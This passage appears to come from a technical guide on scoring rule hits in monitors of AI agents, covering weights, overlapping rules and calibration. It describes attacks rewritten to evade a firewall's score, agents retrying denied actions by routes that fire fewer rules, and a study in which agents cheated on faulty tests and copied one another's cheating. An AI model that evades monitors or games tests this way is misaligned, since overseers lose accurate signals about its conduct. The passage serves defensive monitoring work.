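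They also tested attacks that adapt to the firewall. A program repeatedly rewrote each attack without changing its effect, for instance by inserting comments or writing numbers differently, and kept the versions that lowered the firewall's score. On the second dataset, with all the rules switched on, this cut the detection rate from 86.60% to 60.62% for logistic regression and from 61.00% to 39.12% for the hand-set sum.

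Floris and colleagues found that training a similar additive model put most of the positive weight on rules that rewritten attacks could evade. Training on a mix of original and rewritten attacks spread the weight over more rules. Logistic regression trained this way detected 79.85% of newly rewritten attacks.

Another remedy was to cap the size of every weight, so that evading one rule can't change the total much. On the first dataset, a model with capped weights still detected 98.26% of rewritten attacks, compared with 88.89% for logistic regression. On the second dataset, the capped model did slightly worse than logistic regression when all the rules were on, so capping is not a reliable fix by itself. Agent monitors may face a mild form of this problem even without an attacker, because an agent whose action is denied often tries another route, which may set off fewer rules.

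More recent firewall research has mostly moved away from reweighting. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) ran 901 SQL injections from a commercial scanner against CRS at level 1, which detected 87.9% of them. The paper's own learned system detected 96.9% of SQL injections, but comparing two whole systems doesn't show how much better weights alone would have helped. *WAPP* (2026) learns from trusted traffic what each part of a website should accept, such as which fields and characters, and turns this into rules a person can inspect.

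### When rough weights do nearly as well

Older research in psychology suggests that fitting weights is often not worth the trouble. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared regression with sums whose weights were equal or even random, apart from having the right sign. These are some of the correlations between prediction and outcome:

| Outcome | Cases and predictors | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
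|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression predicted better than equal weights only in the study of patients, which had 78 cases per predictor. With fewer cases per predictor, its weights fitted chance patterns in the sample and predicted worse for new people. Dawes estimated that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor to outperform equal weights.

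Equal weights do well because many different sets of weights rank cases in nearly the same order. If X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Choosing the right sign for each weight matters more than choosing its exact size, and experts are good at choosing signs. Dawes quotes an earlier summary of the skill required, which is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

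The argument requires each predictor to point in a known direction whatever the values of the others, and all predictors to be on a common scale. Dawes put them on a common scale by dividing each one by its standard deviation. Giving every rule the same number of points does not do this. A rule that fires on 2% of actions has a standard deviation of 0.14, and one that fires on 0.02% has a standard deviation of 0.014, so equal weighting in Dawes's sense would give the rarer rule about ten times as many points per hit.

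Most threats that CRS detects score 5 points, so its total is close to a sum with equal weights. With the full rule set, it did far worse than fitted weights. Dawes's conditions didn't hold there, since some rules pointed the wrong way, many fired on the same attacks, and there were about 385 training attacks per rule, which is plenty for regression. On the 20 rules at level 1, which are meant to keep false alarms low, the hand-set points did as well as the learned ones. This fits Dawes's view that choosing good indicators matters most.

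Dawes was also concerned with ranking, and a score that ranks cases well can still give poor probabilities. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) tested scores with at most five signs on six public datasets. One method fitted a regression and then replaced every weight with plus or minus 1, called unit weights. Ustun and Rudin measured ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For predicting whether released prisoners would be arrested again, this chance was 0.698 with unit weights and 0.699 with carefully fitted points. But the predicted risks were off by an average of 21.8 percentage points with unit weights, compared with 2.4 with fitted points.

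Unit weights ranked cases almost as well on one other dataset, about breast cancer, and scored 0.02 to 0.07 lower on the remaining four. They also had some advantage in this comparison, because the regression had already chosen the signs and their directions from the data.

### Learning whole-number points

The fitted points in that comparison were small whole numbers, and each total had a probability. CHADS₂, a medical score for the risk of stroke, has the same form. A patient gets 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and 2 points for an earlier stroke. Each total has a corresponding risk, from 1.9% at 0 points to 18.2% at 6. A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS₂, but a program can also learn such points from data.

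Rounding the weights of a fitted regression to whole numbers, the obvious way to build a point score, can badly distort them. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a lasso regression with weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The strongest sign then counts the same as each of the next two, and the other three disappear. The lasso penalty also distorts the weights before rounding, because a penalty strong enough to remove most signs shrinks the weights of those that remain.

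Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, avoids rounding by considering only whole-number points, for example from −5 to 5. It searches for the combination with the lowest logistic loss, and a user can limit the number of signs or add other requirements. The search also tracks how much better any other combination could be, so when it finishes, the user knows that no better table exists under those limits. If the best table is not good enough, the limits are too strict or the signs too weak. On all six datasets, RiskSLIM found the best table or a good one within 20 minutes.

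In RiskSLIM, one point always multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7, so the scale is coarse. FasterRisk lets the value of a point vary. It first finds a good set of unrounded weights, then swaps features in and out to find other sets that fit nearly as well. It multiplies each set by a range of numbers and rounds the weights one at a time, each time choosing the rounding that should harm the fit least.

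Rules A and C show why it helps to multiply the weights before rounding them. Their weights of 3.49 and 2.63 both round to 3, although A is the stronger rule. Multiplied by 1.15, they become 4.01 and 3.02, which round to 4 and 3 with almost no error.

One of the tables that Liu and colleagues produced estimates the chance that a breast lesion is malignant in patients having a biopsy:

| Sign | Points |
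|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
| Age 45 or older | 1 |
| Age 60 or older | 3 |

A 50-year-old whose lesion has a circumscribed margin and none of the other signs scores −4, which corresponds to a risk of 9.7%. If the lesion had an irregular shape instead of a circumscribed margin, the score would be 5 and the risk 65.4%. FasterRisk runs in minutes and ranked cases better than RiskSLIM, which often ran out of time on the larger datasets. It also returns many tables of similar quality, so an expert can reject one that contains an implausible sign.

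An agent monitor could apply either method to its rule hits, and reviewers would still see a short list of points. However, risky actions are much rarer than the outcomes in these tests. In the six datasets that Ustun and Rudin used, between 11% and 59% of cases were positive, so it is less clear how well such small point values work when the base rate is one in 1,000.

### How many labelled risky actions a rule needs

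In medicine, a common rule of thumb asks for at least ten *events* per variable, where an event is a case with the outcome that the model predicts. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* gives the calculation:

events per variable = the smaller of (events, non-events) / number of weights to fit

Risky actions are the smaller group for agents, and adding benign ones does not raise the number of risky cases per rule. At ten per rule, a monitor with 20 rules would need 200 labelled risky actions. If one action in 1,000 is risky, a team labelling at random would have to label about 200,000 actions to find them.

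The rule of ten events per weight has weak support. van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, note that only one of three earlier simulation studies backed it, and their own simulations showed that other factors matter too, including the total number of cases. Newer formulas account for how common the outcome is and how well the model should predict it. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* gives an example with 19 weights and an outcome rate of 18.5%, which needs 91 events, or 4.8 per weight. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk* calculated a need for about 927 events, or 7.9 per weight, with 118 weights and an outcome rate of 7.6%.

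These averages can hide a problem with rules that rarely fire. *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* considers a sign that doubles the risk of an outcome with a base rate of 1%. Detecting this effect takes over 5,000 people if half of them have the sign, and over 14,000 if only a tenth do. A monitor may have 200 labelled risky actions for its 20 rules, but a rule that fires on 2% of risky actions will have fired on only about four.

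Counting the risky actions on which each rule fired is therefore more useful. If the rule has also fired on many benign actions, this count largely determines how precise its points are. The figures below use the scale where 10 points double the odds, and the last column gives an approximate 95% range.

| Risky actions on which the rule fired | Standard error of its points | The rule's effect on the odds could be off by a factor of |
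|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

With fewer than about five labelled risky actions per rule, a team is probably better off with estimated likelihood ratios, and can use its labels to check that each rule's weight has the right sign. Between five and 20, it can fit the weights with a ridge penalty. The penalty can pull each weight towards the team's estimate instead of towards zero, so a rule with little data stays close to the estimate. Above 20, fitted weights should usually do better than estimates, except for rules that have fired on only a few risky actions. The team can merge those with similar rules or leave them at their estimated points.

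A team can use all the risky actions it has and only a random sample of benign ones. Sampling the benign actions changes the constant but not, on average, the rules' weights. Finding the risky actions is harder. Reviewing only what the current rules flag will miss any risky action that sets off no rule, so the rules will look more sensitive than they are. Staged attacks are quicker to collect, but the weights will then suit those attacks, and a small change in method can make them much less effective, as the rewritten SQL injections showed.

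## Correcting for rules that fire together

Total scores can be badly wrong even when every rule's likelihood ratio is correct, because several rules often respond to the same fact, so their hits are not independent.

### One read, counted twice

A new rule B in the invented example fires when an action touches a path that the team has marked as sensitive. Like rule A, it fires on 40% of risky actions and 2% of benign ones. A team that judges each rule separately would calculate a ratio of 20 for B and give it 43 points, the same as A.

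Suppose the only paths the team has marked are its credentials files. Rule B then fires exactly when A does and adds no information, but a plain sum still counts it. For an action that triggers A, B and C, the calculation becomes:

1/999 × 20 × 20 × 10 = 4,000/999, or about 4

Odds of 4 correspond to a probability of 80%. The true figure is still 16.7%, because A and C fired on these same 12 risky and 60 benign actions before anyone wrote rule B. The score has risen from 76 to 119, passing 100, which means even odds. The relative error is even larger for an action that only reads a credentials file, where the sum gives 29% but about 2% of such actions are risky.

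Most rules overlap only in part. Say the team has also marked its payroll folders as sensitive and has forgotten to mark some of its credentials files. Among the actions on which A fires, B now fires on 80% of the risky ones and 50% of the benign ones. Once A has fired, these are the rates that matter for B, so its extra ratio is 80% / 50% = 1.6:

1/999 × 20 × 1.6 × 10 = 320/999, or about 0.32

This is a probability of about 24% if C is still independent of the other two. After a hit on A, a hit on B adds 7 points instead of 43. The total is the same if we start with B and then count what A adds.

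### Finding the overlap in logs

To find overlapping rules, a team can count how often each pair fires together, with one count for risky actions and another for benign ones. For the partial overlap, the counts are:

| | Risky | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 32 | 999 |
| A only | 8 | 999 |
| B only | 8 | 999 |
| Neither | 52 | 96,903 |
| A and B, if they were independent | 16 | 40 |

The two rules fire together on risky actions twice as often as independence would predict, and on benign actions 25 times as often. The plain sum therefore overstates the odds by a factor of 25 / 2, or 12.5, whenever both fire. Dividing the naive ratio of 400 by 12.5 gives 32, which matches the ratio in the first row (32% of risky actions against 1% of benign ones).

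Measuring the correlation between rules across all actions, without separating risky from benign, can mislead in both directions. A sum treats rules A and C correctly, yet in a training set that is half risky they would fire together on 6.0% of actions, compared with 3.5% if they were independent across the whole set. A team that dropped one of them because of this correlation would lose good evidence. In live traffic, nearly every action is benign, so the overall correlation is almost entirely the correlation among benign actions and reveals very little about risky ones.

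Even a strong correlation within both groups can be harmless. If A and B fired together twice as often as expected on risky actions and on benign ones, the two effects would cancel, and the true ratio for an action that triggered both would be 400.

The same counts can show that a sum is too low. Suppose benign programs rarely read a key and contact a new host in one command, but programs that steal keys often do, so that A and C fire together on 25 risky actions and only 20 benign ones. An action that triggers both rules is then 56% likely to be risky, but the sum still gives 16.7%.

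The benign column is easy to fill in because unlabelled traffic is a good stand-in for it. The risky column needs labels, but a team without them can still put an upper limit on B's extra points. In its logs, B fires on about half of the actions on which A fires. B can't fire on more than 100% of the risky actions on which A fires, so its extra ratio is at most 2 and its extra points are at most 10, well below the 43 it would get in a plain sum.

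A second check needs no pairs at all. The team groups actions by the number of rules that fired and compares the average probability from the sum with the share that proved risky. With A and B partly overlapping, and with silences counted as evidence, the example gives:

| Rules that fired | Actions | Probability from the sum | Share that is risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94,032 | 0.03% | 0.04% |
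| 1 | 4,872 | 0.58% | 0.55% |
| 2 | 1,056 | 21.7% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 40 | 80% | 24% |

The sum is about right when one rule fires and far too high when two or three do, which is the typical sign of double counting. A reviewer can see this by labeling a random sample of 100 of the 1,056 actions in the third row. The sum predicts about 22 risky actions in that sample, and the reviewer would find about three.

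### What each remedy costs

The next table compares ways of scoring rules A and B when they partly overlap, using the scale where 10 points double the odds. The points include the evidence from a rule not firing, so rule A considered by itself is worth 50 instead of 43, and an action that triggers neither rule scores zero. The correct values are 39 points when only one rule fires and 59 when both do.

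| Method | One of A and B fires | Both fire | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 50 | 100 | Leaves the overlap uncorrected |
| Merge them into one rule | 49 | 49 | A second hit adds nothing |
| Take the group's highest points | 50 | 50 | A second hit adds nothing |
| Cap the group at 60 points | 50 | 60 | Somebody has to choose the cap |
| Fit the weights jointly | 30 | 60 | Needs enough labelled risky actions for every rule |
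| Joint weights and an interaction term | 39 | 59 | Needs an extra weight for each pair, or 190 for 20 rules |
| Tabulate whole hit patterns | 39 | 59 | Has about a million patterns for 20 rules |
| Bayesian network that links A and B | 39 | 59 | Somebody has to decide which rules to link |

The plain sum is 41 points too high when both rules fire, which overstates the odds by a factor of about 17. The first three remedies need no labelled pairs, and all come within 11 points of the correct score, or roughly a factor of two in the odds. The cap looks especially good here because 60 happens to be close to the correct score. For a team with few labels, a cap or a maximum within each group of related rules is probably enough. Unlike merging, both keep the original rules visible to a reviewer.

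Sometimes the duplicates are repeated reports of one event, and a monitor can remove them before adding up the points. Splunk's *Removing redundant alerts with the dedup command*, a help page for a widely used security product, explains how to make each event count only once towards the total. Splunk describes its newer score for users and machines as a weighted average whose components include the sum of the risk points and the highest single value. Including the maximum reduces the effect of many overlapping findings, but it does the same for independent findings.

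*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) compares several of these methods on the same warning signs, using simulated logs of a large technology company with 26 types of attack. In one method, *noisy-OR*, each new signal closes part of the remaining gap between the score and 1, much as Sematext's session score approaches 100. The last column shows the share of attacks each method detected when analysts could tolerate ten false alarms a day.

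| How the signals combine | Attacks detected | False alarms a day | Detected within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 61% | 399 | 2% |
| Noisy-OR | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Noisy-OR, counting separate detectors instead of rules | 58% | 78 | 18% |
| Maximum | 16% | 0.9 | 16% |
| Noisy-OR with a discount for rules that fire often | 62% | 30 | 49% |

The third method targets double counting by preventing two rules in the same detector from counting as separate evidence. It removed nearly three quarters of noisy-OR's false alarms and lowered detection by 4 percentage points. Taking the maximum over all signals also avoids double counting, but it can't combine several weak signals, and it missed most attacks. This is a good reason to take the maximum only within a group of related rules.

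The discount for frequent rules helped far more than any of these. A rule that fires often mostly fires on benign activity, so the discount is a rough substitute for a likelihood ratio. Poor weights were evidently a bigger problem than overlap, as they were for the web firewall whose sum of hand-set weights performed worse when more rules were added. Canale's simulator records every event and nearly always links it to the right user or machine, so real systems would probably detect fewer attacks.

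Correcting for overlap is of little use if the scores being added aren't comparable. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) combines votes from seven internal detectors that examine records of which programs touched which files and network addresses. The system detected 13 of 14 attacks with 37 false positives when it converted the detectors' scores to percentiles, but only 8 of 14 with 2,378 false positives when it rescaled each detector's scores to a common range using their lowest and highest values. Under such rescaling, one extreme value can squeeze all the other scores into a narrow band, while percentiles depend only on rank.

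### What joint weights can and cannot fix

If B fires on exactly the same actions as A, the two weights that logistic regression fits only have to add up to the 50 points that A is worth alone. Any split fits equally well, and a ridge penalty picks 25 and 25 because an even split has the smallest sum of squares. The fitted points no longer show what each rule is worth by itself. A reviewer who sees 25 points for reading a credentials file may think the rule is weak. If B stops working because somebody renames the folders, the score for the same read falls by half.

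With the partial overlap, the best-fitting weights are about 30 points each. When both rules fire, these weights give a probability of 3.4%, close to the true share of 3.1%. They are less accurate when only one rule fires, giving 0.45% when the true share is 0.79%. A model that gives each rule a single weight can't match every row of the table, so the fitted weights are a compromise between the rows.

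Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, work out when a compromise is necessary. They study panels of language models that each vote yes or no on an item, which is the same problem as a set of rules that fire or stay silent. Their model ties votes together in pairs, and under it the correct log-odds are:

log-odds = constant + a weight for each hit + a further weight for each pair of hits

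The weight for a pair of rules is the strength of their association among risky items minus its strength among benign ones. If each pair's association is equally strong in both groups, the pair weights are zero and a plain sum of corrected single-rule weights is exact. Otherwise, no choice of single-rule weights makes the sum exact.

With only two rules, a team can calculate the pair weight from the counts of joint hits. The strength of the tie is the logarithm of this ratio:

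(both fire × neither fires) / (only A fires × only B fires)

For rules A and B, the ratio is 26 among risky actions and 97 among benign ones. The pair weight, which engineers call an *interaction term*, is therefore ln(26 / 97), or −1.32, which is −19 points. Rules A and B are worth 39 points each, so when both fire the total is 39 + 39 − 19 = 59.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the idea with six language models as judges. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. The methods had to infer how reliable and how closely tied the judges were from their votes alone, without correct answers. These are the shares of items that each method classified correctly:

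| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote that assumes independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Weighted vote corrected for ties | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Corrected vote with pair weights | 90% | 79% | 68% |

On the first two tasks, most of the improvement came from correcting the weights of an ordinary sum. On summaries, the pair weights contributed slightly more. The methods had 1,000 to 3,000 items to learn from and only 15 pairs of judges. An agent monitor with 20 rules and 200 labelled risky actions would have to estimate 190 pair weights from much less evidence, so it should probably add only the few that somebody has a reason to expect.

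Redundant hits are easier to correct for because they are still evidence in the same direction and only need fewer points. Joint weights fail more seriously when one hit changes the meaning of another. Suppose one rule fires when an agent deletes a customer record, and another fires when it writes an audit entry reporting a deletion. Doing both or neither is normal, but a deletion without an entry is suspicious, as is an entry for a deletion that never happened. Each rule would need positive points to catch its own suspicious case, but then the normal case in which both fire would get the highest score. An interaction term with a large negative weight solves this, as does a rule that fires when exactly one of the two events occurs.

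### A Bayesian network for system calls

*Bayesian Event Classification for Intrusion Detection* (Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues, 2003) describes a detector that could handle such dependence. It monitored *system calls*, a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. Four models each scored the details of a call from 0 (normal) to 1 (very unusual), based respectively on the length of a piece of text, its mix of characters, its structure, and whether a value came from a known short list.

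Most detectors of the time added up such scores. Kruegel and colleagues argued that this causes false alarms because some attacks are unusual in only one respect, so the threshold has to be low enough for a single high score to pass it. In an invented example, an attack scores 0.95 on one model and 0.05 on each of the other three, for a total of 1.10, while a harmless call scores 0.40 on all four, for a total of 1.60. Part of this problem comes from the scale of the scores rather than from adding them. If a score of 0.40 is common among harmless calls, its likelihood ratio is about 1 or lower, and it should add nothing.

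Their alternative was a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each one. The network accounted for how confident each model was after training. It also had two links between models. One represented the fact that an odd mix of characters usually comes with an odd structure, the same kind of overlap as between A and B. The other represented the character test's unreliability on short text. The researchers filled in the tables from their own knowledge before the test and did not adjust them afterwards.

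They trained the four models on two attack-free weeks of the 1999 Lincoln Labs data, a public collection of recorded activity with staged attacks, and tested them on the following two weeks. With each method set to catch every attack, the network raised half as many false alarms as the sum, and the sum raised all of those too. The false alarms that the network avoided were on calls with short text, which it handled correctly because it linked text length to the character test. The improvement therefore came from relying less on a model when it was unreliable, and the test provides no evidence that correcting for redundancy helped.

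The test covered attacks on only four programs, and other researchers had already criticised the data. It also compared the network with a sum of raw scores, so the network's advantage might have been smaller if the sum had used fitted weights. A designer could get much of the benefit in a point score by letting the character rule fire only on longer text.

*Anomalous System Call Detection*, a longer follow-up by Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, says that a simple weighted sum can't give reliable results because the models' scores often contradict one another. A sum can handle contradiction alone, since it can add positive and negative evidence. The difficulty arises when the weight one score deserves depends on another score, as it does with short text.

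### Is naive Bayes just a sum?

*Naive Bayes* multiplies likelihood ratios as if all hits were independent. Kruegel and colleagues dismiss it, saying that it classifies events exactly as well as a thresholded sum of the models' outputs. If this were true, calculating likelihood ratios would be pointless unless one also modelled the dependence between hits.

Naive Bayes does amount to a sum with a threshold, as the remark says, but the numbers added must be logarithms of likelihood ratios. Other sums can rank actions differently. If rules A and C are worth one point each, an action that triggers only A ties with one that triggers only C, whereas naive Bayes gives the first a probability of 1.4% and the second 0.6%. For graded scores like those of Kruegel and colleagues, a sum of raw outputs matches naive Bayes only if adding 0.1 to any model's output always multiplies the odds by the same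 factor.

In Canale's simulation, the sum of raw signals detected 2% of attacks within ten false alarms a day. Naive Bayes with learned ratios detected 37%, although it was tested on different simulated worlds. Both methods ignore dependence between signals, so most of the gap must come from the weights.

Ignoring dependence still hurts detection. A *stacking* model, which learns from labelled cases how to combine the detectors' outputs, detected 59% on the same test worlds as naive Bayes. Noisy-OR with the discount for frequent rules, which needs no labelled attacks, detected 45%, also more than naive Bayes. Double counting is one likely reason naive Bayes did worse, because many of the signals in the simulation come from related rules.

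### Scoring whole patterns

With only a few detectors, a team doesn't need to model the dependence. Gu, Cárdenas and Lee (2008), in *Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems*, treat each combination of alarms as a single piece of evidence. They measure how often each combination occurs in attacks and in normal traffic, and divide the first rate by the second. The system flags the combinations with the highest ratios, going as far down the list as the acceptable false-alarm rate allows. By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, no other method of combining the alarms detects more attacks at the same false-alarm rate, if the ratios are correct.

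Three detectors produce eight combinations of results, and there are 256 ways to choose which combinations to flag. Ranking the combinations by ratio reduces these to nine, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. Requiring all the detectors to agree might not be among the best nine, and neither might accepting an alarm from any of them.

Gu and colleagues give a theoretical example with two detectors:

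| Alarms | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Both | 5 |
| Neither | 2 |
| Second only | 2/5 |
| First only | 1/3 |

The system should flag events with both alarms first, then events with no alarms, then events with one. No additive point score can produce this order, because each alarm would need negative points for an event with one alarm to rank below an event with none, and events with both alarms would then rank lowest instead of highest.

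They recorded 30 minutes of web traffic at Georgia Tech, about five million packets. They used half for training and inserted web attacks into the other half at a base rate of 0.00082, close to the one in 1,000 of the invented example. Snort looked for known attack signatures, while PAYL and NetAD looked for unusual bytes in different ways. An alarm from PAYL alone deserved priority over alarms from both Snort and NetAD without one from PAYL.

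A monitor that counts votes would get this wrong because it ranks two alarms above one. A weighted sum can get it right if PAYL gets more points than the other two combined. The experiment is therefore good evidence against counting votes equally. The theoretical example is a stronger argument than the experiment for tabulating patterns, though real rules may rarely behave as strangely as the detectors in that example.

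Tables of patterns also run out of data quickly as rules are added. Five rules have 32 patterns, and 20 rules have 1,048,576, nearly all of which will never have occurred on a labelled risky action. A practical compromise is to tabulate patterns only within small groups of overlapping rules and add the results across groups. Rules A and B would share a table with four rows, and C would keep its own points. This is exact if the groups are independent of one another both among risky actions and among benign ones.

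### Merging alerts and combining beliefs

People sometimes suggest two older techniques from intrusion detection for this problem, although neither really measures overlap. Valdes and Skinner (2001), in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, merge alerts that seem to describe the same attack. Their program compares features of each new alert, such as source address, target and time, with those of earlier alerts, and scores the similarity of each feature from 0 to 1. It merges the alerts if the weighted average of these scores is high enough and no essential feature scores below its own minimum. The similarity scores for types of attack come from a table that the researchers filled in by judgment, giving 0.8 to a probe followed by a connection violation, for example.

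Over three weeks of live monitoring, the program reduced 4,439 alerts to 604. Merging alerts can keep a later score from counting one attack many times, but the test measured the number of alerts, not whether the merged ones belonged together. The method is called probabilistic, but its weighted average of similarities isn't the probability that two alerts have the same cause. Merging can also discard useful evidence. If two independent detectors flag the same theft, they corroborate each other, but a score that counts merged alerts would treat them as one.

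*Dempster–Shafer theory* combines degrees of belief from several sources and lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. Yu and Frincke (2005), in *Alert Confidence Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems with Extended Dempster-Shafer Theory*, applied it to two alert analysers, one at the edge of a network and one inside. They left no belief uncommitted, so the rule for combining two beliefs *p* and *q* became:

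combined belief = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This rule is equivalent to adding the two log-odds, so it double counts in the same way. Two sources that each report 70% produce a combined belief of 84%, even if both relied on the same log. The rule also counts the base rate twice when each report already includes it, which was Szolovits's objection to merging reported probabilities. If two sources find nothing unusual and both report a base rate of one in 1,000, their combined belief is about one in a million.

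Yu and Frincke were more concerned that the rule gives every source equal weight. In their example, a poor detector gives 2%, a good one gives 70%, and the combined belief is only 5%. They added an exponent for each source, which multiplies that source's log-odds by a weight, as in logistic regression. With a weight of 0.2 for the poor detector, the combined belief rises to 52%.

In their test, each analyser alone found 12 of 16 attacks. The basic rule kept only the alerts that both analysers reported and found 9 (56.3%). The weighted rule found 15 (93.8%) with no false alarms. Sixteen attacks are too few to show much, and giving each source its own weight corrects for unreliable sources better than for overlap between them. A team with enough labelled cases to fit such weights could use logistic regression instead.

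### When a link between agents is evidence

A monitor that watches many agents also has to decide what to do when a rule fires on several of them. If 50 agents use the same tool, and the tool reads a credentials file every time it starts, rule A fires 50 times because of one design decision. Treating these hits as separate evidence of an attack would count that decision 50 times. But agents can also copy bad behaviour from one another, and then a hit on one agent is a reason to be more suspicious of the next.

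Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of copying. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited writing code just to get past a test, and doing so counted as cheating. In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could read the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one cheater and 64 agents that always submitted honest work.

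Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The odds of cheating were about 38 times as high in the first group, a difference of 53 points on the scale used here, which is more than rule A adds. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Each case was a separate risky action, so a monitor that merged them as duplicates would have hidden the spread.

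Neighbours might also cheat together because they are working on the same difficult problem, so the network figures alone don't prove that cheating spreads. Other experiments in the study changed only what the agents saw, and their results support the idea that it does spread. When Vaid added a single cheat to the shared record, labelled as accepted work, the share of agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86% for the model GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

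The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat in any of 84 cases after seeing an accepted cheat. In the networks, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. So a team can't use 53 points as a standard value and would have to measure the effect among its own agents.

The figure also assumes that the neighbour cheated, but usually the only evidence is that a rule fired. Suppose a neighbour has triggered rule A, so its action has about a 2% chance of being risky. With the rates from Vaid's networks, this raises the agent's own chance of cheating from 2% to about 2.8%, which is worth 5 points. Adding many points for a neighbour makes sense only after a reviewer has confirmed that the neighbour cheated.

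Links can also help in other kinds of monitoring. Canale simulated passing part of each signal's weight along the links between users, machines and programs. This raised detection of attacks that crossed several systems from 62% to 81%, with at most ten false alarms a day. Detection of attacks confined to one system rose only from 63% to 66%.

An agent monitor could use a rule that fires when an agent has read a confirmed cheater's work before acting. This would exclude the 50 agents that merely share a tool. The rule should use only the hits on the neighbour's own actions, not its total score. Otherwise the two agents' scores raise each other, and a single hit gets counted repeatedly.

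## Turning a score into a probability and checking it

When rules A, B and C all fire on an action, the plain sum gives it an 80% chance of being risky, although only 24% of such actions are. A team can correct this figure without changing the weights by instead reporting the share of labelled actions with the same total that proved risky. This step, called *calibration*, changes the probability attached to each total but not how the totals rank the actions.

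### Same order, new numbers

Any formula that gives higher totals higher probabilities, such as the S-shaped curve in logistic regression, leaves the flagged actions unchanged if the team converts the threshold too. Each detection rate therefore still comes with the same false-alarm rate. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that such a formula also preserves the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

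Recalibrating scores without converting the threshold can make decisions worse. In one test, a system accepted an answer if its score was at least 50%. Recalibration pushed many scores below 50%, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss per decision rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

The invented example shows a problem that calibration can't fix. Rules A and B partly overlap, and the points include the evidence from rules that don't fire, so A and B are worth 50 points each and C is worth 38. Counts are rounded.

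| Rules that fire | Points | Actions | Risky | Probability from the sum | Share that is risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94,032 | 36 | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| C only | 38 | 2,923 | 16 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| One of A and B | 50 | 1,949 | 11 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| One of A and B, with C | 88 | 65 | 5 | 11% | 7.4% |
| A and B | 100 | 991 | 22 | 22% | 2.3% |
| All three | 138 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 24% |

Actions that score 100 points from A and B are less likely to be risky than actions that score 88 from C and either A or B, because A and B mostly reflect the same fact and C adds a new one. If reviewers have time to check 105 of these actions and go in order of points, they find about 11 risky ones, compared with about 14 if they go in order of actual risk. No increasing formula can correct the order, since it would have to rate 88 points above 100. Fitting the weights jointly does correct it, because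 A and B then get about 30 points each, so the two together score about 60 and either one with C scores about 68.

Calibration can't separate tied scores either. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares *ResponseGuard*, a model that screens other models' answers, with a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning guard's probabilities were at 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. With false alarms limited to 1%, that guard kept about a tenth of its detection rate. Recalibration would give every action scored 1 the same new probability.

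Improving the ranking can make the probabilities worse. In *STARS*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored agents' tool calls using the user's request and the context, then added a score for what the tool can do. On familiar types of attack, the combined score ranked risky calls slightly better (up from 0.195 to 0.204), but the average gap between the score and the target risk grew from 0.216 to 0.277.

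### Fitting the conversion

To calibrate the score, a team needs labelled actions that weren't used to choose the weights, because fitted weights look better on their training data than they will on new actions. The final test needs another separate set. Setting points by hand uses no labels, so all of them can go to calibration and testing. Closely related actions, such as an agent's repeated attempts at one blocked call, belong in the same set, because otherwise the test partly repeats the training data. Zhang and colleagues kept all variants of a case together for this reason.

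The next step is to group the calibration actions into score bands and record the share in each band that proved risky, as in the last column of the table above. A team that labelled every risky action but only one benign action in 100 has to count each labelled benign action 100 times, or the shares will be far too high.

The observed shares are often erratic, so the team fits a curve to the labelled actions. *Platt scaling*, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for another kind of classifier, uses a straight line in log-odds:

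log-odds = a + b × score

This is a logistic regression with the score as its only input. On the example it gives:

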